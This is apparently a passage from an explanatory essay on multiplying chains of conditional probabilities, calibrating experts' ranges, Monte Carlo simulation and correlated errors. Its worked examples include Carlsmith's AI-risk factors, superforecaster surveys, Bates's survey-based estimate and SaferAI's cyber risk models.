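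Kaufman asked readers for more cases and offered one himself. Businesses often estimate what proportion of people will complete a process, such as buying something online, by multiplying the proportions who complete each step. He thought this worked much better than guessing the overall proportion directly, though he gave no figures. These businesses can often count how many earlier customers completed each step, but nobody can make such counts for Carlsmith's factors.

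Forecasting tournaments could test conditioning directly. Organisers would ask people for the probability of a later event supposing that an earlier one happens, then ask again just after the earlier one has happened. Other news would also change individual answers, but these changes should roughly cancel out across hundreds of questions. If the second answers were consistently higher, people would be updating too little when they only imagine the earlier event, as Yudkowsky suspects.

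### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's six factors

The largest set of answers to a single chain of this kind comes from the forecasting company Good Judgment, which asked superforecasters to estimate Carlsmith's factors. Twenty-one of them worked alone in September 2022, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them. Everyone could revise their answers until May 2023. The middle columns show the median answers.

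| Factor, given those above it | September 2022 | May 2023 | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| The systems become possible and affordable | 67.5% | 80% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 50% | 58% | 40% |
| Deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 25% | 65% |
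| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 13.5% | 5% | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% | 95% |
| **Product of the figures above** | **0.9%** | **0.2%** | **5%** |
| **Median of the forecasters' own totals** | **0.3%** | **1%** | – |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith did for the first three factors and much lower ones for the last three. He regards the last factor as largely a question of ethics, so the gap between their 40% and his 95% may have little to do with forecasting.

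In May 2023 the median total was 1%, about five times the product of the medians, but in September 2022 the product was about three times the median total. The fallacy could explain the 2023 difference, with multiplication pushing the answer below what the forecasters believed, but it would not explain the 2022 difference.

Even when every forecaster multiplies perfectly, the product of the medians can be higher or lower than the median of the products. In this invented example, three forecasters estimate two factors, and only the third forecaster's answers differ between the two cases.

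| | Case 1: factors | Case 1: product | Case 2: factors | Case 2: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 80%, 10% | 8% | 80%, 10% | 8% |
| Second forecaster | 10%, 80% | 8% | 10%, 80% | 8% |
| Third forecaster | 20%, 20% | 4% | 50%, 50% | 25% |
| Medians | 20%, 20% | 8% | 50%, 50% | 8% |

The median of the products is 8% in both cases, but the product of the medians is 4% in the first and 25% in the second, even though nobody in either case has made a mistake or a biased estimate.

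The effect is large in the real data. In September 2022, twenty of the superforecasters gave a number for all six factors. Multiplying each person's figures and then taking the median gives 0.14%, compared with 0.9% for the product of the medians. Most of these forecasters thought at least one factor was very unlikely, but they disagreed about which one, so the median for each factor doesn't reflect many of the low answers. The mean of the same twenty products is 1.5%, mostly because of two people whose factors multiply to about 8% and 16%. The figure quoted as "the superforecasters' estimate" can therefore change tenfold depending on how the quoter combines the answers.

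Good Judgment also asked the forecasters whether their product differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. Their published totals allow a numerical check. Of the 18 people who gave a number for the total in September 2022, 13 gave the product of their own factors or something very close to it. They probably calculated it, so their totals can't reveal a conflict between multiplication and intuition. One person's figures are averages of two sets of answers and needn't match. The other four disagreed with their own arithmetic:

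- One gave a total of 15%, although the factors multiply to 0.4%.
- One gave 5%, although the factors multiply to 0.007%.
- One gave 5% instead of 2.8%.
- One gave 12% instead of 16%.

The two forecasters with the largest gaps each gave a total identical to their figure for the disempowerment factor, so they may have misunderstood what the total was for. Their gaps may therefore not be evidence that chains produce estimates people don't believe. Excluding these two forecasters leaves one total above the product and one below it.

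The superforecasters also showed little sign of avoiding extreme probabilities. Of their 123 numerical answers about the factors, 20 were 95% or higher and 18 were 5% or lower. But some of the 95% answers should perhaps have been 99%, and other experts may be more reluctant to give extreme probabilities than people selected for their forecasting records.

Good Judgment's other questions split the risk into only two factors. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it did, losing control of it would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. The product is 2.4%, more than ten times the 0.2% from six factors. Using more factors could have lowered the estimate, but the two-factor estimate also covers 130 more years and a broader set of disasters, so we can't tell from this comparison how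 much each difference contributed.

### How often ranges contain the truth

An analyst can let experts express uncertainty by asking for a range for each factor instead of a single number. But people's ranges are usually too narrow. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, report that 90% ranges typically contain the true value about 50% of the time. They asked information-technology professionals and students at a Californian university about both the industry and the university, so that each group was expert on one subject and not on the other. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the true value but were also narrower, so they contained it about as often as the novices' ranges did.

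Other professionals have done no better. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) found that financial executives' 80% ranges for stock-market returns contained the actual return only 36% of the time. *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Campbell and Moore, 2024) reported that economists were on average 53% confident in their forecasts but were right 23% of the time.

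If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range that contains the true value only half the time needs to be about 2.4 times as wide. An expert with this degree of overconfidence who predicts between 100 and 140 attacks next year would need to widen the range to roughly 70 to 170. Small adjustments for overconfidence are therefore unlikely to be enough.

Researchers can't check a range for the probability of a one-off event, such as Carlsmith's fifth factor, the way they can check a range for the number of attacks against the eventual count. The evidence on ranges for quantities is a reason to distrust a range for such a probability, but it doesn't show exactly how to correct it.

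### The four-step question

Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tried to improve coverage by changing the question. In the usual three-point format, an expert gives a low value, a high value and a best guess, and the analyst has decided beforehand that the range should be, say, an 80% range. The four-step format lets the expert choose the range first:

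1. Realistically, what is the lowest the value could be?
2. Realistically, what is the highest it could be?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the range you gave contains the true value?

The analyst then stretches or shrinks each range to a common level of confidence. Suppose an expert's best guess is 160 attacks in a year, and the expert is 60% confident that the number is between 100 and 300. To get a 90% range, the analyst can simply multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by the ratio of desired to stated confidence, 90 / 60 = 1.5. The lower end becomes 160 − 1.5 × 60 = 70 and the upper end 160 + 1.5 × 140 = 370.

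This rule is crude. Under a bell curve, going from 60% to 90% confidence requires almost double the width, which would give roughly 43 to 434. An analyst who uses the rule can therefore restore some of the overconfidence that the question was meant to remove.

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the four-step question in three small studies, two with a total of 45 experts on infectious disease and one with 34 ecologists and biologists. The experts' 80% ranges contained the truth about 68% of the time, an average shortfall of 12 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 4 to 20. The four-step question did moderately better than the three-point format, but the margin of error for that difference almost reached zero. The four-step question probably helps, but it leaves experts overconfident, and the shortfall may differ for 90% ranges or unprecedented events.

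### Investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate

The IDEA procedure, named for its four stages (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), puts the four-step question to a group of experts. Each expert first investigates the question and answers it alone. The organiser then shows everyone the answers without names, and the group discusses the evidence, the reasons for differences, and whether they have all understood the question the same way. The experts don't have to agree. Each makes a second estimate in private, so that a senior or talkative member doesn't dictate the result. The organiser then aggregates the answers, often by taking a plain average.

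For conditional factors, the discussion lets the group check whether everyone is imagining the same scenario. One expert might picture $1 trillion of damage as a series of frauds and another as a failed coup by AI systems, and their estimates of what happens next would differ for that reason alone.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol*, tested the procedure on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups and scored the answers once the results were known. Group averages almost always scored better than individuals' answers, and discussion improved the judgements further. But every group used the same procedure, so the study can't show how much better IDEA is than alternatives such as averaging the first answers from a larger number of people. It also gives no reliable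 estimate of how much more often experts' ranges on other subjects would contain the true value if they used IDEA.

How the experts' ranges are combined also affects coverage. If one expert gives a range of 10 to 20 and another gives 40 to 60, averaging the endpoints produces a range of 25 to 40, which includes almost none of the values that either expert considered likely. Averaging the two probability distributions instead gives a range of roughly 10 to 60, which is less convenient but preserves the disagreement.

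Murray and colleagues follow the IDEA procedure in their method for modelling AI risks, and describe the estimates they collect as three-point estimates. The evidence from Speirs-Bridge and colleagues suggests adding a fourth question, about confidence. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little data on actual harm from AI to check a model against. Until there is more, analysts can include questions about related quantities whose true values they know and the experts don't, such as the number of attacks reported in an obscure past year, and count how many of the experts' ranges miss the true value.

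## Multiplying ranges by Monte Carlo simulation

Monte Carlo simulation combines experts' ranges for each factor and weights each combination of values by its probability. Multiplying all the low ends together, and then all the high ends, does not account for how likely those combinations are. Carlsmith got a range of 1% to 40% this way, but the low end requires all six factors to be low at the same time, and the high end requires all six to be high. If six factors are independent and each has a 5% chance of lying below its range, the chance that all six do is one in 64 million.

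### How the simulation works

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate how much victims of a certain kind of ransomware pay each year. (Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) For each of six factors, the analyst has a central value and a 90% range that runs from a third of that value to three times it. All the numbers are invented.

| Factor | Central value | 90% range | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 |
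|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 17–150 | 30 | 90 | 70 |
| Attacks per group per year | 80 | 27–240 | 150 | 60 | 140 |
| Share of attacks that break in | 5% | 1.7%–15% | 4% | 2% | 11% |
| Share of break-ins that lock the files | 10% | 3.3%–30% | 12% | 8% | 15% |
| Share of those victims who pay | 10% | 3.3%–30% | 20% | 6% | 7% |
| Average payment | $500,000 | $170,000–$1.5m | $300,000 | $900,000 | $700,000 |
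| **Product** | **$1m** | | **$1.3m** | **$0.5m** | **$7.9m** |

The simulation has five steps:

1. Fit a distribution to each range, which means choosing a curve that puts 5% of the probability below the range, 90% inside it and 5% above. A lognormal curve suits these ranges because it treats a third of the central value and three times the central value as equally far from the centre.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
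3. Multiply the six values.
4. Repeat the drawing and multiplying, usually thousands of times.
5. Sort the products and read off the result. With 10,000 products, the 500 smallest and the 500 largest lie outside the 90% range, the middle one is the median, and their sum divided by 10,000 is the mean.

For these six ranges, the median is about $1 million, the 90% range runs from about $68,000 to $14.7 million, and the mean is about $3.8 million.

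A simulation with 100 draws would typically miss the true mean of this distribution by more than a third, and one with 10,000 would miss it by about 4%. More draws give a more precise estimate of what the six ranges imply, but they don't correct errors in the ranges.

### Independent errors in logarithms

The same figures follow from a short calculation. Taking logarithms turns the product X of the six factors into a sum:

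ln X = ln F₁ + ln F₂ + … + ln F₆

When quantities are independent, the variance of their sum equals the sum of their variances. The variance is the square of the standard deviation σ, so the spreads add as squares:

σ² (of ln X) = σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ₆²

The logarithm of a lognormal factor follows a bell curve, with 90% of its area within 1.645 standard deviations (σ) of the centre. If a factor's 90% range runs from a third of its median to three times its median, its logarithm has σ = ln 3 / 1.645 = 0.668. For the product of six such independent factors, the logarithm has σ = √6 × 0.668 = 1.636. The product's 90% range therefore extends by a factor of e^(1.645 × 1.636), or about 15, in each direction from its median. Multiplying the six low ends together and the six high ends together would have given a factor of 3⁶ = 729 in each direction.

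Because the spreads add as squares, the widest range has the most effect on the range of the product. If five factors each had a range of 1.5 times up or down and a sixth had a range of ten times up or down, the product would have a range of about 12 times up or down. Learning the first five factors exactly would only reduce that to ten, so an analyst with time to research one factor should usually choose the sixth.

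The mean exceeds the median because a product can rise by much more, in dollars, than it can fall. A draw that is ten times too high adds $9 million to the median, while one that is ten times too low subtracts only $0.9 million. For a lognormal distribution,

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

σ² is about 2.68, so the mean is 3.8 times the median, and 79% of the draws fall below the mean. These figures assume that the factors are independent. Errors shared by several factors require a different formula and usually widen the range.

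### A distribution over a probability

A range around the $3.8 million estimate above is easy to interpret because the target is an amount of money. When the target is a catastrophe, the simulation produces a distribution over a probability, which is harder to interpret because the catastrophe will either happen or not. The distribution makes sense if it describes the probabilities the forecaster might assign after learning some further fact.

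For example, an engineer might be 80% sure that the concrete in a dam is sound, in which case it has a 1% chance of collapsing within a century. If the concrete is faulty, the chance is 50%. The engineer's probability of a collapse is the weighted average over the two cases:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%

This is the mean of the distribution. If the engineer's beliefs about a thousand such dams were calibrated, about 800 would have sound concrete, and eight of those would collapse. Of the other 200, 100 would collapse, for a total of 108. The calibrated forecast for each dam is therefore 10.8%.

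Other averages are much lower. The median is 1%, and the geometric mean of odds, which some forecasters prefer, is 2.5%. To calculate the latter, they convert each probability p to odds of p / (1 − p), average the logarithms of the odds and convert the result back to a probability. But if a distribution describes one person's beliefs about a single event, only its mean is a fair price for a bet. An insurer who charged $2.50 a dam and promised to pay $100 for each collapse would collect $2,500 on the thousand dams and pay out about $10,800.

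Simulation also changes the mean less than people might expect, because the mean of a product of independent factors is exactly the product of their means. In the ransomware example, each factor's mean is 1.25 times its central value, so the mean of the product is 1.25⁶, or 3.8, times the product of the central values, as in the simulation. If a forecaster's six probabilities are already fair betting odds, simulating a million combinations from independent distributions with those means gives the same overall probability as multiplying the six numbers.

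The distribution is still useful for deciding what to investigate. The dam's owner can pay for a test of the concrete, which would move the estimate to either 1% or 50%. Someone who saw only the 10.8% figure wouldn't know that the test was worthwhile.

### The number of civilisations in the galaxy

Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used simulation on a question for which the mean really is misleading. Their paper *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) is about the conflict between estimates that the galaxy should contain many intelligent civilisations and the lack of any sign of them. The estimates come from the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the number of habitable planets per star and the fraction of those planets on which life begins.

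The paper gives a simplified example in which a civilisation needs nine things to go right, and the probability of each is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 20%. Each factor averages 10%, so the product of the averages is one in a billion, which gives an expected 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. If the one-in-a-billion figure were certain, an empty galaxy would be practically impossible. When the values vary independently, though, the galaxy is empty in about 21% of simulations, because several factors often come out very small together. The average stays at 100 because some simulated galaxies contain thousands of civilisations.

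The blogger Scott Alexander offered a simpler version, in which God flips a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none.

To apply this to real disagreements, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord collected published estimates of the factors in the Drake equation. In each simulation, they picked one estimate of each factor at random and multiplied them, so one product might combine an astronomer's figure for planets with a biologist's figure for the origin of life. After many repetitions, the spread of the products shows how uncertain the research community is.

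The mean is misleading here because the paper's question is how likely it is that there are no civilisations, and the expected number doesn't determine that probability. In a catastrophe forecast, by contrast, each simulation produces a probability of the event, so the average across simulations is the probability the forecaster wants.

### Bates's estimate of AI risk

Alex Bates, a health economist who writes online as Froolow, applied the same method to AI in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022). He wrote the essay for a competition in which the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and had said that a figure of 3% would greatly change its plans.

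Bates adapted Carlsmith's factors and surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Respondents answered each question with a single number. Bates replaced answers of 0% and 100% with 1% and 99%, then averaged the answers to each question.

| Factor, given AGI and the factors above | All 42 | 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
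| There are strong incentives to build and use the systems | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the systems a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The systems meet situations that give them the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
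| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |

He then ran 5,000 simulations, each time taking every factor from a randomly chosen respondent and multiplying the factors together. Just over half the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of their odds corresponded to a probability of 1.6%, which became his headline estimate. He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that people concerned about AI had overestimated it because they reason badly about uncertain probabilities.

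Bates's explanation is that low draws matter more than high ones. Four factors of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and even a sixth factor of 100% can't raise that. This correctly explains why the distribution is lopsided, with many low products and a few high ones. But the asymmetry doesn't lower the mean, which was 9.65% across his 5,000 simulations. A reader predicted that multiplying the ordinary averages of the survey answers would give nearly the same figure without simulation, and Bates got 9.74% when he tried it.

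The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore depends heavily on the choice of average. Bates used the geometric mean of odds at both stages, which raised the first figure and lowered the second. Suppose three people give a factor 99%, 99% and 30%. The ordinary mean is 76%, but the geometric mean of odds is 94%, because it gives great weight to answers near 0% or 100%. This method produced high averages for the factors, most of which had high answers, and therefore a large product. It produced a very low average for the finished products because many of them were close to zero.

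### Objections and replies

Several readers objected that the betting probability should be the ordinary mean. Bates's figures support them. If 5% of the simulated worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.05 × 50% = 2.5 percentage points to the mean, which is more than 1.6%.

Bates replied that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds and cared much more about the distribution. He compared the problem to buying a house in an area where one bad electrician had wired some of the homes. The average chance of fire might be 10% a year, but each house has either a 50% chance or a 1% chance, and the owner should find out which. This is a good argument for investigating the wiring, but it doesn't justify insuring the house as though the risk were 1.6% before anyone has looked.

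The geometric mean of odds is easier to defend as a way to pool different people's forecasts, and supporters cite comparisons in which it beat the ordinary mean. But Bates's simulation combined answers from up to six people into totals that perhaps none of them would have believed, rather than pooling people's forecasts of the catastrophe.

Suppose an optimist gives each of six factors 10% and a pessimist gives each 99%. The optimist's total is one in a million and the pessimist's is 94%, so the mean of their forecasts is 47%. If a simulation randomly picks one of their two answers for each factor, the mean falls to 2.6%, because nearly every combination includes several of the optimist's answers. One reader used this example to argue that each person's answers reflect a general view of the problem and that a simulation should keep them together.

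Bates had already called his method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" in the essay. He replied that he had found more correlation between the answers than chance would produce, mostly involving the question about how hard it is to build safe systems. He also recalculated the results keeping each respondent's answers together, though missing answers make the comparison slightly inexact.

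| Treatment of the survey answers | Geometric mean of odds | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed between respondents | 1.6% | 9.65% |
| Kept together for each respondent | 2.3% | 17.3% |

He thought the difference was tolerable when people's estimates varied by factors of ten or more. But mixing the answers had cut the ordinary mean nearly in half, and the 17.3% is slightly above the Future Fund's 15%. The same questionnaires can produce almost any headline figure from 1.6% to 17.3%, depending on two choices unrelated to AI.

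A few extreme answers also had a large influence. Removing the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, as another reader suggested, raised the geometric mean of odds to about 7%. Bates accepted that this was an important limitation he had overlooked.

The claim that we probably live in a low-risk world has a deeper problem, which one reader illustrated with urns. Suppose we pick an urn at random and then draw a ball from it, and the overall chance of drawing a dangerous ball is 10%. We could have equal chances of picking an urn with a 9.9% risk or one with a 10.1% risk. We could also have equal chances of a 1% or 19% risk, or a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk and a 10% chance of a 99.1% risk. All three procedures are equally dangerous, but the chance of picking a "low-risk" urn is 0%, 50% or 90%. Anyone giving a distribution over a probability therefore needs to state which facts separate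 one world from another. Bates's distribution came from differences between people's answers, and respondents to his survey had no way to say how uncertain each answer was.

He checked the simulation by varying Carlsmith's original numbers by no more than 1%. It returned almost the same result as simple multiplication, so the program was probably working correctly. The share of worlds with a risk below 3% fell from about half to between 35% and 40% when he used only the experts' answers, or when he used adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers. Merging related factors until only four remained made very low-risk worlds somewhat rarer but barely changed the geometric mean of odds. He called this a very basic test of the model's structure and planned a second essay on the subject. These checks test the calculation and its sensitivity to assumptions, but they can't show whether the respondents'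 opinions are right.

### SaferAI's cyber models

SaferAI's method, published in December 2025, uses simulation mainly to estimate amounts of harm. The simulation is the last of six steps. Murray and colleagues first select scenarios. In cybersecurity, their lists of attackers, targets and types of attack give 560 combinations, which they narrow down using past incidents and expert advice. They then divide each scenario into factors and estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Next, they choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems, and ask how each factor would change if attackers had a system that could solve harder tasks.

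Experts are typically asked how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malicious software if a particular benchmark task were the hardest its AI system could reliably solve. They answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, so that the team can later use a new system's benchmark score to look up its risk. For each task they answer the full four-step question, including the confidence step, although the team calls the results three-point estimates.

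In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues found that the nine human experts disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts and the amount of damage than about probabilities. The disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Because the squares of the spreads add, uncertainty about quantities probably accounts for most of the final range's width.

Completing one model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, so the team also tried using language models as estimators. They describe giving a model five invented professional profiles, such as someone who tests companies' defences by attacking them, and averaging the five answers. In the cyber study, the AI estimates of probabilities were close to the human ones. The AI estimates of quantities were often much lower, so the total risk was lower too, and the gap widened for more capable systems. The AI estimators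 also gave narrower ranges, which isn't an advantage without evidence that the ranges contain the truth, since human experts' ranges are usually too narrow already.

For the simulation, the team fits a beta distribution to each probability, a flexible curve that stays between 0% and 100%. For quantities it uses a related curve called the PERT distribution, which has a lower limit a, a most likely value m and an upper limit b, with

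mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If the number of criminal groups were at least 10, most likely 40 and at most 250, the mean would be (10 + 160 + 250) / 6 = 70. Unlike the lognormal curve, this one never produces a value above its upper limit.

In each round, the computer picks one expert at random and draws all the factors from that expert's distributions. An optimist's answers therefore stay with the same optimist's other answers, which avoids the main problem with Bates's method. The draws then pass through a network that shows how the steps of an attack fit together. Where an attack needs every step to succeed, the model multiplies the probabilities, and where any one of several routes is enough, it calculates

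P(at least one route works) = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…(1 − Pₙ)

The formula treats the routes as independent. If a common cause, such as the attacker's skill, affects several steps, the team can add it to the network as a separate factor. The models leave out other connections. For example, the simulation doesn't link the number of groups attempting an attack to its chance of success, though more groups would probably attempt an attack that succeeded more often. The team also sets the probability of success by unlisted routes to zero for simplicity.

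In seven of the nine cyber scenarios, the modeled risk was higher with the AI systems available at the time than without AI. It rose considerably further for a system that could solve every task in the benchmarks.

Little evidence yet shows whether these figures are right. In one test, the team secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was reviewing, and he objected to all three. This suggests that he was reading carefully and could recognise implausible numbers, but a test with one reviewer and three alterations can't show that the other nine were accurate. The AI estimators' answers differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points when the team described the same system by its scores on two different benchmarks. This result shows only that the answers were consistent, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that methods that agree may all be wrong.

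They propose better tests, such as publishing predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people with cyber tasks. One of their models already predicts that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, one of the two benchmarks, criminal groups will carry out many more ransomware attacks in which they also steal the victim's data. The team expects the increase to be large enough for firms that track cybercrime to notice, so the prediction can be tested.

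### Whether simulation justifies confident claims

Murray and colleagues say that using ranges and simulation lets them make claims about overall risk "with high confidence". But they accept that their method partly shares the weakness of safety cases, which need near-certainty about every supporting claim.

Simulation can't remove that requirement. If a system is safe only when six safeguards all work, and each has a 95% chance of working given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all six work is 74%. Replacing each 95% with an independent distribution whose mean is 95% leaves the answer at 74%.

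A simulation can always support a confident statement about a quantity if the statement is weak enough. In the ransomware example, 90% of the draws exceed about $120,000, so the analyst could report 90% confidence that victims pay more than that. This might help a regulator with a threshold of $100,000, but not one with a threshold of $5 million, because the range extends far above and below $5 million.

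The simulation does not test whether the experts' ranges are too narrow, so its 90% range is also only as reliable as theirs. Suppose their 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time, as earlier research found to be typical, and that their errors are independent and centred on the right values. Each range would then need to be about 2.4 times as wide on the logarithmic scale to deserve 90% confidence, and the product's stated 90% range would also contain the truth only half the time. A correct 90% range for the product would extend by a factor of about 700 in either direction instead of 15, and the claim that payments exceed $120,000 would be right about 70% of the time.

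The team's simulation also covers only uncertainty about average values, not chance variation from year to year. Suppose everyone knew that an attack on a power grid had a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $1 billion. The expected damage would be exactly $10 million a year, with no uncertainty, but the actual damage would be zero in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The method can therefore support a statement such as "we are 90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 million", but the team also hopes to give the probability that next year's damage will exceed that amount, which would require a further simulation of individual years. The difference between the two kinds of claim is small for common attacks and very large for rare disasters. Murray and colleagues recognise that their method probably underestimates risks with extreme outcomes and recommend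 modelling those separately.

### Wider ranges

An analyst who suspects overconfidence might ask the experts for wider ranges, or stretch the ranges they gave. This should improve coverage if the central values are reasonable, but it also changes the mean, sometimes absurdly. Stretching the six ransomware ranges by 2.4 times on the logarithmic scale leaves the median at $1 million but raises the mean to almost $3 billion. Nearly all of that mean comes from rare draws in which several factors take values no expert had in mind, including percentages above 100%. A bounded curve would exclude the most extreme draws, but the mean would then depend heavily on where the analyst put the limits.

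Widening the range around a probability can raise or lower the final estimate. A 2% estimate can be too low by much more than it can be too high, so widening its range tends to raise the mean. Widening the range around a 95% estimate tends to lower the mean, because most of the room for error is below it. If wider ranges reduced the mean of six such factors from 95% to 80% each, their product would fall from 74% to 26% without any new evidence about the catastrophe. Before widening the range, the analyst should ask the expert whether the original figure was already a fair betting probability. If it was, the wider distribution should keep the same mean.

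## Errors that the factors share

A simulation that draws each factor separately treats errors in the factors as unrelated, but they are often related. One mistaken belief can lead an expert to underestimate all six factors in a chain.

Three kinds of dependence can cause this problem. One is dependence between events, as when a single flood disables both a plant's main safeguard and its backup. This dependence would exist even if engineers knew everything about the equipment.

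Even if the two safeguards never fail for the same reason, an engineer who takes both failure rates from one outdated catalogue will be wrong about both in the same direction. This shared error comes from what the engineer knows, not from how the safeguards behave.

Dependence between experts arises when five engineers all consult that catalogue. Their estimates will agree closely, and averaging them won't remove the catalogue's mistake.

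In *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022) distinguish dependence between events from dependence between the uncertainties about their probabilities. They find that either can greatly change the result. Analysts generally assume that the uncertainties are independent.

### Two possible worlds

Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to happen, and a forecaster thinks the world is equally likely to be fragile or robust. Each of the six has a 90% chance of happening in a fragile world and a 10% chance in a robust one. The six are independent within either world.

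Asked about any one factor, the forecaster should answer 50%. Multiplying six such answers gives 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. The true figure is the average of the two worlds:

P(all six) = ½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ = 26.6%

Multiplying the six estimates gives a probability that is 17 times too low, even though none of the estimates is wrong. Over many such problems, half of the factors given 50% would come true, so the forecaster would be badly calibrated on the catastrophes despite being perfectly calibrated on the factors.

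Using correct conditional probabilities fixes the error. The first factor is nine times as likely in a fragile world as otherwise, so if it happens, the chance that the world is fragile rises from 50% to 90%. The probability of the second factor is then 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%.

| Factors that have happened | Chance that the world is fragile | Probability of the next factor | Running product |
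|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 90% | 82% | 41% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 89% | 36.5% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 90% | 32.8% |
| 4 | 99.98% | 90% | 29.5% |
| 5 | 99.998% | 90% | 26.6% |

People seldom give answers like these, because raising the second factor from 50% to 82% requires overcoming the habit of judgement that Yudkowsky complained about. Analysts can make the problem worse by asking different experts about different factors. If they ask an economist about the second factor and an engineer about the fourth, neither has much reason to consider how the other factors should affect their estimate.

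A forecaster who moved halfway from 50% to the right answer on each factor would say 50%, 66%, and then about 70% for the remaining four. The product is 7.9%, which closes only a quarter of the gap between 1.6% and 26.6%.

The example uses two very different worlds. If each factor instead had a 70% chance in one world and a 30% chance in the other, the true figure would be 5.9%, and with 60% and 40% it would be 2.5%. The simple product is 1.6% in every case. A forecaster can therefore multiply unconditional estimates without much harm if their uncertainty is mostly about unrelated details, but not if they are torn between two overall views of how things work.

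### When dependence lowers the risk

Positive dependence raises both the chance that all the events happen and the chance that none do. If any one of the six events were enough to cause the catastrophe, treating them as independent would put the probability of catastrophe at 1 − 0.5⁶, or 98.4%. The correct probability is 1 − ½ × (0.1⁶ + 0.9⁶), or 73.4%, because in a robust world there is a good chance that none happen.

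PTC's *Product Rule*, a page from the software company's reliability manual, describes the same reversal for machine parts that fail together under the same load. Suppose each of two parts works 99% of the time. A machine that needs both parts works 98.01% of the time if they fail independently, but 99% of the time if they only fail together. A machine that needs just one of them works 99.99% of the time if they fail independently, but 99% of the time if they only fail together, which makes it a hundred times more likely to fail.

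Some factors also make others less likely. Suppose a serious AI accident and a later loss of control each have a 50% chance. If an accident led governments to impose strict rules, the chance of losing control might be 20% after an accident and 80% without one. The chance of both is then 10%, although multiplying the two overall figures gives 25%. Multiplying therefore overstates the risk of this sequence for a forecaster who expects warnings to work. It understates the risk for one who thinks an accident mainly reveals incompetence, since an accident would then make a later loss of control more likely.

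Division reverses the effect too. Someone estimating the number of families in a country might divide the population by the average family size. If both figures are too high by the same proportion, the answer is exactly right.

### Correlated ranges

The formula for combining ranges needs one more term when errors are correlated. With independent factors, the variances of the logarithms simply add. With correlated ones, every pair of factors contributes something as well. If each of n factors has a logarithm with standard deviation s, and every pair has the same correlation r, then

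variance of ln X = n s² + n(n − 1) r s² = n s² (1 + (n − 1) r)

A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always move together. If the errors follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, then when one factor is too low, any other has a two-in-three chance of being too low as well. A correlation of 0.5 seems modest for six judgements by the same person about the same subject.

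The table applies this to the ransomware example. Each of the six factors had a 90% range from a third of its central value to three times that value, and the median total was $1 million.

| Correlation r | 90% range extends up and down by a factor of | Mean total |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 7 | $2 million |
| 0 | 15 | $3.8 million |
| 0.1 | 27 | $7.4 million |
| 0.25 | 57 | $20 million |
| 0.5 | about 150 | $110 million |
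| 1 | 729 | $3.1 billion |

If the errors in the six factors have a correlation of r = 0.5 with each other, the variance of the product's logarithm is 3.5 times as large as it would be with independent errors, and the product's range grows from a factor of about 15 in each direction to about 150. At r = 1, all six factors are at their low ends together, so the low end of the product is the six low ends multiplied together.

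Suppose an expert's range for each factor has exactly 90% coverage, but the errors have a correlation of 0.5 across factors. An analyst who simulates the factors independently will report a 90% range for the product that contains the true value only about 62% of the time. Training the expert to give better ranges can't fix this, because each range is already well calibrated.

The means in the lower rows of the table are less reliable because, as with the stretched ranges, they depend heavily on rare, extreme draws. But the mean does rise, starting at low correlations.

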